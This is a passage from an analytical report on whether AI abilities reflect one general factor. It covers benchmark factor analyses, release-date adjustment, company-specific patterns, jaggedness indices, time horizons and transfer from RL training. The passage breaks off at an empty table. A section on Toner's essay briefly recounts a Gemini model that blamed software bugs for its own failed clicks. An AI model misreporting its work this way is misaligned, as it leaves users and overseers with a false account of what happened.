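### Removing the effect of release date

For the most advanced models, developers mostly keep parameter counts secret. Zhu used release dates instead. Date adjustment means fitting a straight line to each benchmark,

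$$z_{ij} = a_j + b_j d_i + r_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, $d_i$ is its release date, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the line's intercept and slope. The residual $r_{ij}$ is how much better or worse the model did than the line predicts for its date. The researcher then repeats the factor analysis on the residuals.

Zhu took the scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A configuration is one model at one setting, so a model with several levels of reasoning effort can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools, such as handling a bank customer's request. The other eight cover science, coding, long documents and following instructions.

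Before the adjustment, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the three explained together. The adjustment reduced this share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but Zhu extracted three because a single factor's share would be 100% by definition.

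The size of that drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one more than twice as large as the estimate. The estimate also depends on which models Zhu included. With one row for each of 89 distinct models, the first factor's share was 90.2% and the drop was 24.1 points. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, the drop was 16.5 points after removing date alone and 9.3 points after removing both date and compute. Removing more can give a smaller drop because the share compares the first factor with the other two, so an adjustment that weakens all three need not reduce it.

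Zhu decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis. The drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reports that the test failed. Zhu chose the threshold after misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as an effect of removing scale, and kept it after discovering the mistake. The interval is so wide that the difference between 14.9 and 15 hardly matters.

Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. In a three-factor solution, which parallel analysis did not support, all four loaded mainly on the same factor. But a test of factual knowledge and a second test of work in a computer terminal, which Zhu classed as scientific coding, also loaded heavily on that factor, so it is hard to interpret as a separate ability for economic work.

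Zhu also ran a test that doesn't depend on counting factors. It hides one benchmark and predicts models' scores on it from the other eleven, comparing predictions based on a model's average score with predictions based on its position on three factors. Each time, the test re-estimates the factors without the hidden benchmark or the models it is predicting scores for.

The single index accounted for 77% of the variation on the economic benchmarks. Using three factors raised this to 81% under ridge regression, which fits straight-line relationships and discourages large coefficients. Mean squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. It fell by 0.036 under another linear method. But with two methods that use decision trees, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18.

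The linear result is probably more reliable, because the tree methods made larger errors even with the single index, and 96 rows are not many for methods that flexible. However, the plan hadn't specified a method, so Zhu chose the main comparison after the plan was fixed. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks slightly better than one index did, which suggests that models differ in more than one way, and not only on economic tasks.

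Predicting a few points better doesn't show a separate cause, though. An average gives every benchmark the same weight, while the three-factor method can give more weight to tests that resemble the hidden one. When it predicts one terminal benchmark, for instance, the other terminal benchmark is among the eleven it predicts from. A model that is good at using a terminal would do well on both, whether its developer worked on that skill specifically or it came from general training. Zhu says hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test, but did not run it.

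### Why date adjustment cannot settle the matter

Newer models have more compute, better data and better training methods, so release date is a proxy for real improvement. Zhu notes that adjusting for release date removes this progress along with any other effects of time. If a general ability has been rising over time, the adjustment will remove much of it from the analysis.

Suppose a standardised test score is the sum of three independent parts, with invented variances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first part follows release date, the second is unrelated to date, and both affect every test. The third is specific to each test. Any two tests then correlate at 0.8, and with twelve tests the first principal component captures 82% of the variance. Adjusting for release date removes the first part. The shared variance is then 0.4 out of 0.6, so the correlation falls to 0.67 and the first component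 captures 69%.

These numbers, including the drop from 82% to 69%, fit the single-ability and separate-abilities views equally well. On the single-ability view, general ability rises with time, and some developers are ahead of others at any given date. On the separate-abilities view, scores still move together because developers buy better data for every skill each year, and some can afford more of it than others at any given date.

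More extreme results would be ambiguous too. If general ability rose exactly in step with release date, adjusting for date would remove the factor and leave only the parts peculiar to each test, even though one ability had caused all the agreement. The factor could also survive the adjustment when skills were entirely separate, if one company outspent its rivals on all of them and its models beat others released on the same day. Reasoning settings might also preserve the factor in Zhu's main sample, because if letting a model think for longer raises most of its scores, two configurations with the same release date will differ on many tests at once.

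Adjusting for release date can at least show whether test scores agree only because old models are being compared with new ones. In the available data, that is not the only reason, so a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month can still learn something about how they perform on one test from their scores on the others.

### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

A change in the factor's strength over time could be more informative than a single percentage. If developers follow much the same recipe, both views predict a strong factor. If they then put their effort into different things, as the fifth developer does in the illustration above, the separate-abilities view predicts that the factor will weaken, while the pure single-ability view predicts that it won't.

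Krakauer argues that such a weakening happened in 2024. He says laboratories had been training ever larger models on more data, but then began to diverge, with some concentrating on code or reasoning systems. He collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, so his main analyses use far fewer models and benchmarks. The five-benchmark set consists of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (science). The four-benchmark set leaves out GPQA Diamond.

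| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Date trend removed | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | No | 90% |
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | Yes | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | No | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | No | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | No | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | No | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | No | 64% |

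The paper reports 77% in two different analyses. In one, it is the share of variance on five benchmarks that the first component explains across 19 models after removing the date trend. In the other, it is the share for seven models released between April and September 2024, down from 92% in the previous period. The abstract says the share is 90%, "reducing to 77% by 2024", but the 90% covers all 19 models together, not an earlier period.

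Krakauer thinks the agreement between the two is no coincidence, because models released within a few months of each other have almost no date trend to remove. That is reasonable in principle, but the earlier period should then also show a share close to 77%, unless the factor really did weaken. The earlier period's models span thirteen months instead of six and range much more widely in ability. They include both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models.

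A narrower range lowers correlations even when one ability is responsible for all of them. In the invented example above, halving the shared variance reduced the correlation from 0.8 to 0.67, regardless of whether the halving came from adjusting for date or from a more uniform group of models. Correlations also fall as the best models approach full marks on a test, because the remaining differences between them depend more on noise and on faults in the questions. The average score on the five tests rose from 59% in the first period to 80% in the second.

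The 64% figure is much weaker evidence than the others because it comes from only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated random scores would give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance on average, so the result is close to what chance would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be run on so few models. Where he could run it, it kept only one factor. He calls the evidence for a second dimension suggestive.

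Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the scores of the 19 models, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a gain on one kind of task comes with a loss on another. But the method makes most of this result inevitable. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one test must be offset by lower scores on others. If the five tests have equal variance, the average correlation must then be about −0.25, almost exactly what he found.

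The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting, because the arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs those will be. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science. But when Krakauer analysed the two periods separately, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.13 in the second, with seven models in each. He suggests that laboratories may have begun to treat mathematics and science differently, but correlations from seven models can vary this much by chance.

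## Where models and domains depart from a single ranking

A single scale such as the ECI cannot represent a reversal, in which one model is better than another at coding but worse at mathematics. It can still represent unevenness that all models share, such as every model being better at mathematics than at counting objects in a picture, as long as the models rank in the same order on both.

### A second component that looks like Claude

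Epoch AI looked for a second pattern in the scores behind the ECI. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing. Epoch AI estimated each one by averaging the scores on that benchmark from the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks, giving more weight to the more similar models. It then ran a principal component analysis on the completed table.

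The first component captured about half of the variance, much less than the 75% to 90% in the other recent studies. This is probably because this table covers more varied tests, including video questions and the factory-building game Factorio, and leaves out the oldest benchmarks. All the component's weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it was close to a plain average.

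The second component was only about as large as parallel analysis would require, and the rest looked like noise. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Multi-step tasks on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks in real operating systems | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
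| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The bottom five were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, which differ greatly in general ability, so this component doesn't just track general ability as the first one does.

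### Does the pattern reflect Anthropic's priorities?

Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. It did not make a similar effort in advanced mathematics, and its models did not become exceptional at it.

Chance doesn't explain the pattern very well, because random noise would not be expected to group models by company. If a quarter of the models in the table were Claude models (an invented share), five models drawn at random would all be Claude about once in a thousand tries. But successive Claude models are similar, and two of the five are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the five count as only two independent draws, the chance rises to one in sixteen. Epoch AI also noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and a component that singled out Gemini models would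 have been just as striking.

Missing data is a more serious worry. If one Claude model did unusually well on The Agent Company and three others were never tested on it, the first would probably be among the nearest neighbours of the other three. The imputation would then copy part of its result into their rows, making one observation look more like four. Parallel analysis allows for this only if its random tables have the same gaps, filled in the same way. Epoch AI says only that these tables have the same shape as the real one.

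The apparent weakness in mathematics also calls for caution. The first component's weights are all positive, so the second must have some negative weights to be orthogonal to it. Any strength it picks out therefore comes with a relative weakness somewhere, but orthogonality doesn't determine where. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the only mathematics test among the largest weights, and early models scored close to zero on it. Epoch AI applied a logit transformation before filling in missing scores, which makes the difference between 2% and 4% as large as the difference between 50% and 67%, so one or two solved problems could matter a lot.

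The positive weights also don't match Anthropic's priorities especially well. Most are on tests of operating a computer or doing office work, and the weight on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, isn't among the largest.

Later evidence makes the coding strength more convincing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses a separate version of the ECI for each subject, so its results don't depend on a borderline component. Most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general ECI would predict, and worse on mathematics. But the gap in mathematics was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Claude later overtook some rivals. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while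 Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch AI's test and GPT-5.5 about 75%.

A weakness that disappears this quickly is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how Anthropic builds models. Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics, which would support Epoch AI's explanation, or its models may have improved in general, with mathematics improving later than other skills.

Differences between companies also appear outside the popular benchmarks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models, some at several reasoning settings, for as many distinct and coherent ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions. The number of ideas a model gave correlated at 0.76 with the number it gave on general questions. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions, and OpenAI's on the general ones. But an OpenAI model helped judge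 whether answers were incoherent or repetitive, so differences in style might explain some of this difference between the companies.

### Reversals among the newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are close enough in overall ability that the lead can visibly change from one test to another. The table draws on OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra*, an independent test run by Artificial Analysis (2026), and a September comparison summarised on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page.

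| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Who published the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59% | 52% | Artificial Analysis |
| ECI | 166 | 164 | Epoch AI |
| ECI for software engineering | 164 | 167 | Epoch AI |

The clearest reversal is that Astra leads Claude by about 10 points on FrontierMath but trails it by about 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. The exam has roughly 2,500 questions, so chance in their selection would explain only a point or two of the gap. Differences in the tools or software around the models could explain more. OpenAI ran its own models, but its table doesn't list who ran Claude on this exam. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate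 a competitor's lead.

Coding has no single ranking either, because the leading model depends on the test. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, by 2 points in OpenAI's run and 7 in Artificial Analysis's. Fable 5.1 leads on Epoch AI's combined measure of software engineering.

FrontierMath Erdős is much less informative about the ranking. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra solved two problems (3%). If Astra and an equally good Claude model solved two problems between them, and each was equally likely to solve either problem, Astra would solve both a quarter of the time. The result is impressive as mathematics,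 but a benchmark this hard can't yet rank the leading models reliably.

A new model can also fall behind its predecessor. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which tests economically valuable work and uses a chess-style rating, Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall order also depends on the index. OpenAI's table gives Fable 5.1 a score of 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Astra 61.2, while the ECI ranks Astra higher.

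These reversals rule out an exact single ranking, but they are small compared with the general rate of progress. The best ECI rose by 16 points in about thirteen months, from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025. At that rate, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering equals two to three months of progress. Astra's ECI is 170 for mathematics, six points above its score for software engineering, or about five months of progress. These conversions assume that subject scores rise about as fast as the general score.

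### Jaggedness, or unevenness by human standards

Comparing models with people reveals a different kind of unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe a model as jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. For each task $i$, they compare the model's score $x_i$ with the human average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

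$$z'_i = \max\!\left(-C,\ \min\!\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The limit $C$, for example 3, stops one extreme result from dominating. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these values across $N$ tasks, where $\bar z'$ is their average:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar z')^2}$$

A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at everything.

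Morris and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mathematics contest, AIME 2025, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, giving a $J$ of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both, by 2.29 standard deviations on the contest and 0.47 on the puzzles, and $J$ fell to 0.91. They describe the newer model as smoother.

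Most of that fall was unavoidable because the contest has only 15 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2, and a perfect score would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Given the improvement on the puzzles, $J$ had to fall to 1.02 or lower however good Gemini 3 Pro was at mathematics. A falling index can therefore mean that a model is close to the maximum score on a test, rather than that its abilities have become more even.

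High jaggedness does not count against the single-ability view. One ability could determine an AI model's performance on both the puzzles and the contest, even if the puzzles required much more of it. The model would look jagged to us because people find the puzzles easier than the contest.

### Four axes instead of one

Adding people to a single scale of capability produces a contradiction. Average people do very well on ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have done the opposite. With capability $C$ and difficulty $D$ as in the ECI's formula, the scale would need both

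$$D_{\text{ARC}} < C_{\text{person}} < D_{\text{GPQA}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{GPQA}} < C_{\text{model}} < D_{\text{ARC}}$$

which would make each benchmark harder than the other.

A four-axis version of the ECI from September 2026 avoids this by giving every test-taker four abilities, $\theta_{i1}$ to $\theta_{i4}$. The expected score of test-taker $i$ on benchmark $b$ has the form

$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{ik} - D_b\right)$$

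Here $c_b$ is the score from guessing, such as 25% with four options, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on ability $k$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The abilities add up, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The developers also tried a version that required every ability at once, but it did not converge.

They named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on it. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, and "scientific knowledge and reasoning" covers GPQA, FrontierMath, and questions on chemistry and biology. "Agentic capabilities" covers long tasks such as freelance projects and software engineering, and "legacy QA" covers older question-answering tests. They estimated that the best models outperformed every group of people on science, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, they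 estimated that the models were about level with skilled generalists and below experts.

The index was much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores left out of the fit. The improvement was about 1,000 points on a measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. It is unclear how much of this improvement reflects differences among AI models, because the comparison also included people. A single axis describes people badly, so much of the improvement may come from the second to fourth axes separating people from AI.

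The axes are also uncertain. Only 6% of the table has scores, and an average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and nudged the estimates for each new release in a model family above those for the previous one. Repeated runs then produced consistent axes, but assuming that newer releases are better also builds in some of the tendency for abilities to rise together.

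Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and fitted the scores equally well. In the other six runs, models would overtake committees of experts on agentic tasks around mid-2027, while in these four they were about to overtake every group. The fourth axis may partly reflect the age of the tests, because nobody had run the latest models on the benchmarks that define it most purely. The index gives good reason to doubt a single scale for people and AI, but little reason to think AI has exactly these four abilities.

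### Differences in level and in rate

Time horizons put different domains into a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks by assuming that a model with horizon $h$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability

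$$c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the average $\beta$ from its software tasks, 0.6, at which each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8.

Software, mathematics contests and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, so the difference is mainly in level. A horizon 50 times shorter is $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6, doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of just under two years, which stays constant while both domains keep growing at that rate.

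METR found that the time horizon doubled about every three months on a mock mathematics contest and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. At those rates, the mathematics horizon would grow about 100-fold in the time the driving horizon took to double. But Tesla's software is a separate system and METR measured it by a different method, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether abilities separate inside a general-purpose model.

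Both patterns are compatible with either a single ability or separate ones. If some tasks need more of a single ability, their horizons could be shorter but still grow in parallel with those of other tasks. Horizons could also grow at different rates if the same gain in ability increased the length of task a model can manage by more in one domain than in another.

The estimate for computer use is particularly uncertain. In OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks behind it, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined, so poor tools may have hidden much of what the models could do. METR also warns that its benchmarks cover only a few domains, mostly ones at which AI is relatively good.

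More recent work has updated individual domains but not the whole comparison. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for software since 2024 at 89 days, though a later correction lowered some recent horizons. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), the best horizon on a set of mathematical programming problems rose from 0.09 hours in March 2025 to 4.28 hours a year later, with a fitted doubling time of about 75 days. *Think Fast* (2026) found much slower growth when models could not write out their reasoning, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days depending on the domain. Several of those domains had only a few benchmarks, so the differences between them may be noise. For computer use, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still relies on the 40- to 100-fold gap that METR reported in 2025.

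### Whether the unevenness will last

Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives several reasons to expect AI to remain uneven even as it improves. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and is harder to apply to business strategy or event planning. Some jobs also depend on information that is hard to put into a prompt. She describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances by using awkward university websites, working out which guidance is out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Other work involves opponents who try to make the AI fail, or depends on physical experience, such as building and adjusting laboratory equipment.

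Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all of these things. Her claim is about the order in which that happens and how much time passes between one and the next. People who expect the unevenness to disappear reply that once AI can automate AI research, it can work on its own weaknesses. Toner doesn't rule this out.

The METR comparison offers only limited support for either side. If the lag in computer use stayed constant, capabilities would remain uneven, but each particular failure would last about two years. The comparison also leaves out most of the work Toner has in mind, because benchmark tasks nearly always need few resources to run and mark.

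One of her examples already looks dated. She describes a Gemini model that tried to sell merchandise online and blamed software bugs when it had failed to click the right place. OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen. But clicking is easy to check automatically, so if she is right, developers would fix that kind of weakness early. The finance job is a better test of her argument, because a high score on locating screen items is weak evidence that a model could do it.

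## Whether training on one skill improves the others

The causal question, whether work on one ability raises others, is one that researchers can test by experiment.

### How a transfer experiment works

Transfer is the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. To measure it, a researcher trains several copies of one model, each on a different kind of task, and gives them all the same tests, using questions that none of them trained on. Because the copies start out identical, differences in their scores come from the training or from chance.

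A gain of five points is hard to interpret by itself. It helps to compare it with the gain from spending the same effort on the target skill directly. Let $S_B^0$ be the original model's score on domain B, $S_B^A$ its score after training on domain A, and $S_B^B$ its score after an equal amount of training on B. The transfer ratio is then

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{S_B^A - S_B^0}{S_B^B - S_B^0}$$

A ratio of 1 means that training on A improves B as much as training on B does, which is what we should see if the pure single-ability view is right. If the pure separate-abilities view is right, the ratio should be 0, meaning that training on A has no effect on B. A negative ratio means that training on A makes the model worse at B. In the earlier illustration, where a sixth of any effort spilled over to each of the other skills, the ratio would be a quarter.

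Some gains that look like transfer between skills come from learning to present answers properly. Before such training, a model may know the answer but score zero because it never states it in the form the marking program expects. Almost any training that teaches it to finish with a clear answer will then raise its scores on many tests.

### Learning from automatically checked answers

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm judges each answer against the others:

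$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers then get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and the algorithm uses these values to adjust the weights.

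If all eight answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get all eight wrong 43% of the time, and one that solves it 5% of the time will get all eight wrong 66% of the time. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks the model can already sometimes do. Even if skills need separate training, a model's general ability may determine which of them a developer can train.

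The way answers are checked also differs between domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared final answers with the correct ones in mathematics, ran programs against test cases in coding, and used a small language model to judge open-ended science answers. Most open research has trained models on mathematics and code because they are the easiest to check and have the most problems available.

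### What models gain from mathematics

In the best-known experiment, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and the others with supervised fine-tuning, to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%. It also raised scores by 15 points on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), 11 on coding and 3 on healthcare questions. The model that imitated long solutions improved nearly as much in mathematics, but its coding score fell by 8 points, and its average on conversation, instruction-following and similar tests fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 existing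 models and concluded that reinforcement learning generalises well.

The paper's summary figure exaggerates how well gains in mathematics carry over to other reasoning tests. The figure, about 80%, is the average percentage gain on those tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. Most of it is due to one planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a gain of over 500%. Without that test, the same calculation gives about 15%. The other three tests improved by an average of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26 for mathematics.

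The planning gain is doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model on ACPBench, so the low starting score in the first study probably reflects how that study ran the test. In the later study, training on mathematics problems from the same source raised the score by only 12 points.

It also found losses where Huan and colleagues had found gains:

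| Test | Qwen3-14B, before and after | Gemma-3-12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |

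The training made Qwen better at science and worse at using tools, and it had the opposite effects on Gemma. A single underlying ability can't rise and fall at the same time, so these results are hard to reconcile with the pure single-ability view. Gemma is a weaker test because it barely improved at mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer to other skills.

Training on coding may improve mathematics too. The same study trained another copy of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added to the 48,000 mathematics problems. Both copies trained for 200 steps, so the coding problems replaced some of the mathematics practice. Yet the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, was 46.2% with the added code and 33.1% without it. The study did only one training run of each kind, and the contest is short, but the difference is large.

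The losses from imitation are less certain. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen's score on a science test fell from 42% to zero, and Gemma's fell from 37% to zero. It seems more likely that the models ran out of space or gave answers the program couldn't mark than that they lost all their scientific knowledge.

### How transfer could help one task and hurt another

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* offers an explanation for these mixed results, which is that training made Qwen favour some methods over others. When the model answered each question 16 times, the average number of distinct approaches fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after.

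The paper turns this into a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a system can solve problems by algebra or by trying every case, and initially chooses each half the time. After training on a problem where algebra works, it chooses algebra 90% of the time, so the odds have risen from 1 to 9. For a new problem $x'$, the odds are multiplied by

$$9^{\,c(x',x)}$$

where $c(x',x)$ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. If $c$ is 0.5, the odds rise to 3, and the system chooses algebra 75% of the time on the new problem.

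Training raises the success rate on the new problem from 50% to 75% if algebra works there too, but lowers it to 25% if only trying every case works. So the same training can help or hurt by the same amount, depending on which method the new problem needs. Similarity between the two problems makes the effect stronger but does not determine whether it helps or hurts.

The theory assumes a fixed set of methods, which may be too restrictive. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model might have used those approaches in a larger sample, or training might have taught new ones.

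### Which domains need their own data

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 experiment comes closest to the ideal comparison. They drew 3,000 training problems from each of six domains and trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each set. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training on other domains. They improved much less at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks directly. The pattern was similar at both sizes.

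Training on other domains also helped less when the tests were harder. It helped with easy mathematics and coding tests, but much less with a hard mathematics contest or recent competitive programming problems. It made almost no difference on the hardest tests, such as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, so training in any domain could bring out what it knew. They cite experiments in which Qwen's mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random. This weakens the case for transfer. If a model gets better at mathematics after training on code, the code may have taught it something useful, or it may have needed only a little reinforcement learning of any kind. Training a copy of the model on code with random rewards would help distinguish between these explanations.

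Direct training helped most clearly on logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4%, while three models built from the same base model but trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. This gap probably overstates the difference in skill. The test gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn more than 1%, and the other models may have failed to give answers in the required form.

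The choice of mathematics problems used in training affects how much a model's other skills improve. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on the harder problems, it scored 6 points higher on a mathematics contest than when trained on the full set. But its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. A developer who wants broad improvement may therefore choose different mathematics problems from one who wants the best performance in mathematics.

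Training a model on mathematics or coding seems to do little to improve its performance in medicine, law or finance. In *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 mathematics problems improved at mathematics and coding, but got worse on a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. The same starting model, trained instead on 40,000 coding problems, also got worse on that group. One would expect this if those tests depend heavily on facts that practice at algebra can't teach, such as which drug treats a disease.

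The third copy, trained on questions from many subjects other than mathematics and coding, got better at mathematics and worse on the law, medicine and finance tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that looser reasoning contains the elements of mathematical reasoning. But this copy got worse in its own domain, so it is poor evidence about transfer, and its gain in mathematics could be another case of training bringing out what the model already knew.

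Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the versions they were trained from. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the trained domains and fell by an average of 3.2 elsewhere. In the trained domains, the changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the domain they were trained on, so those eight provide little evidence about whether successful training transfers.

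### Transfer between environments for agents

An agent acts over many steps, for example by searching a website and then placing an order. It trains in an environment, a simulated setting that responds to its actions and checks the result. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of Qwen2.5 in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

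| Trained in | Shopping website | Web search | Crafting game | Household tasks | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
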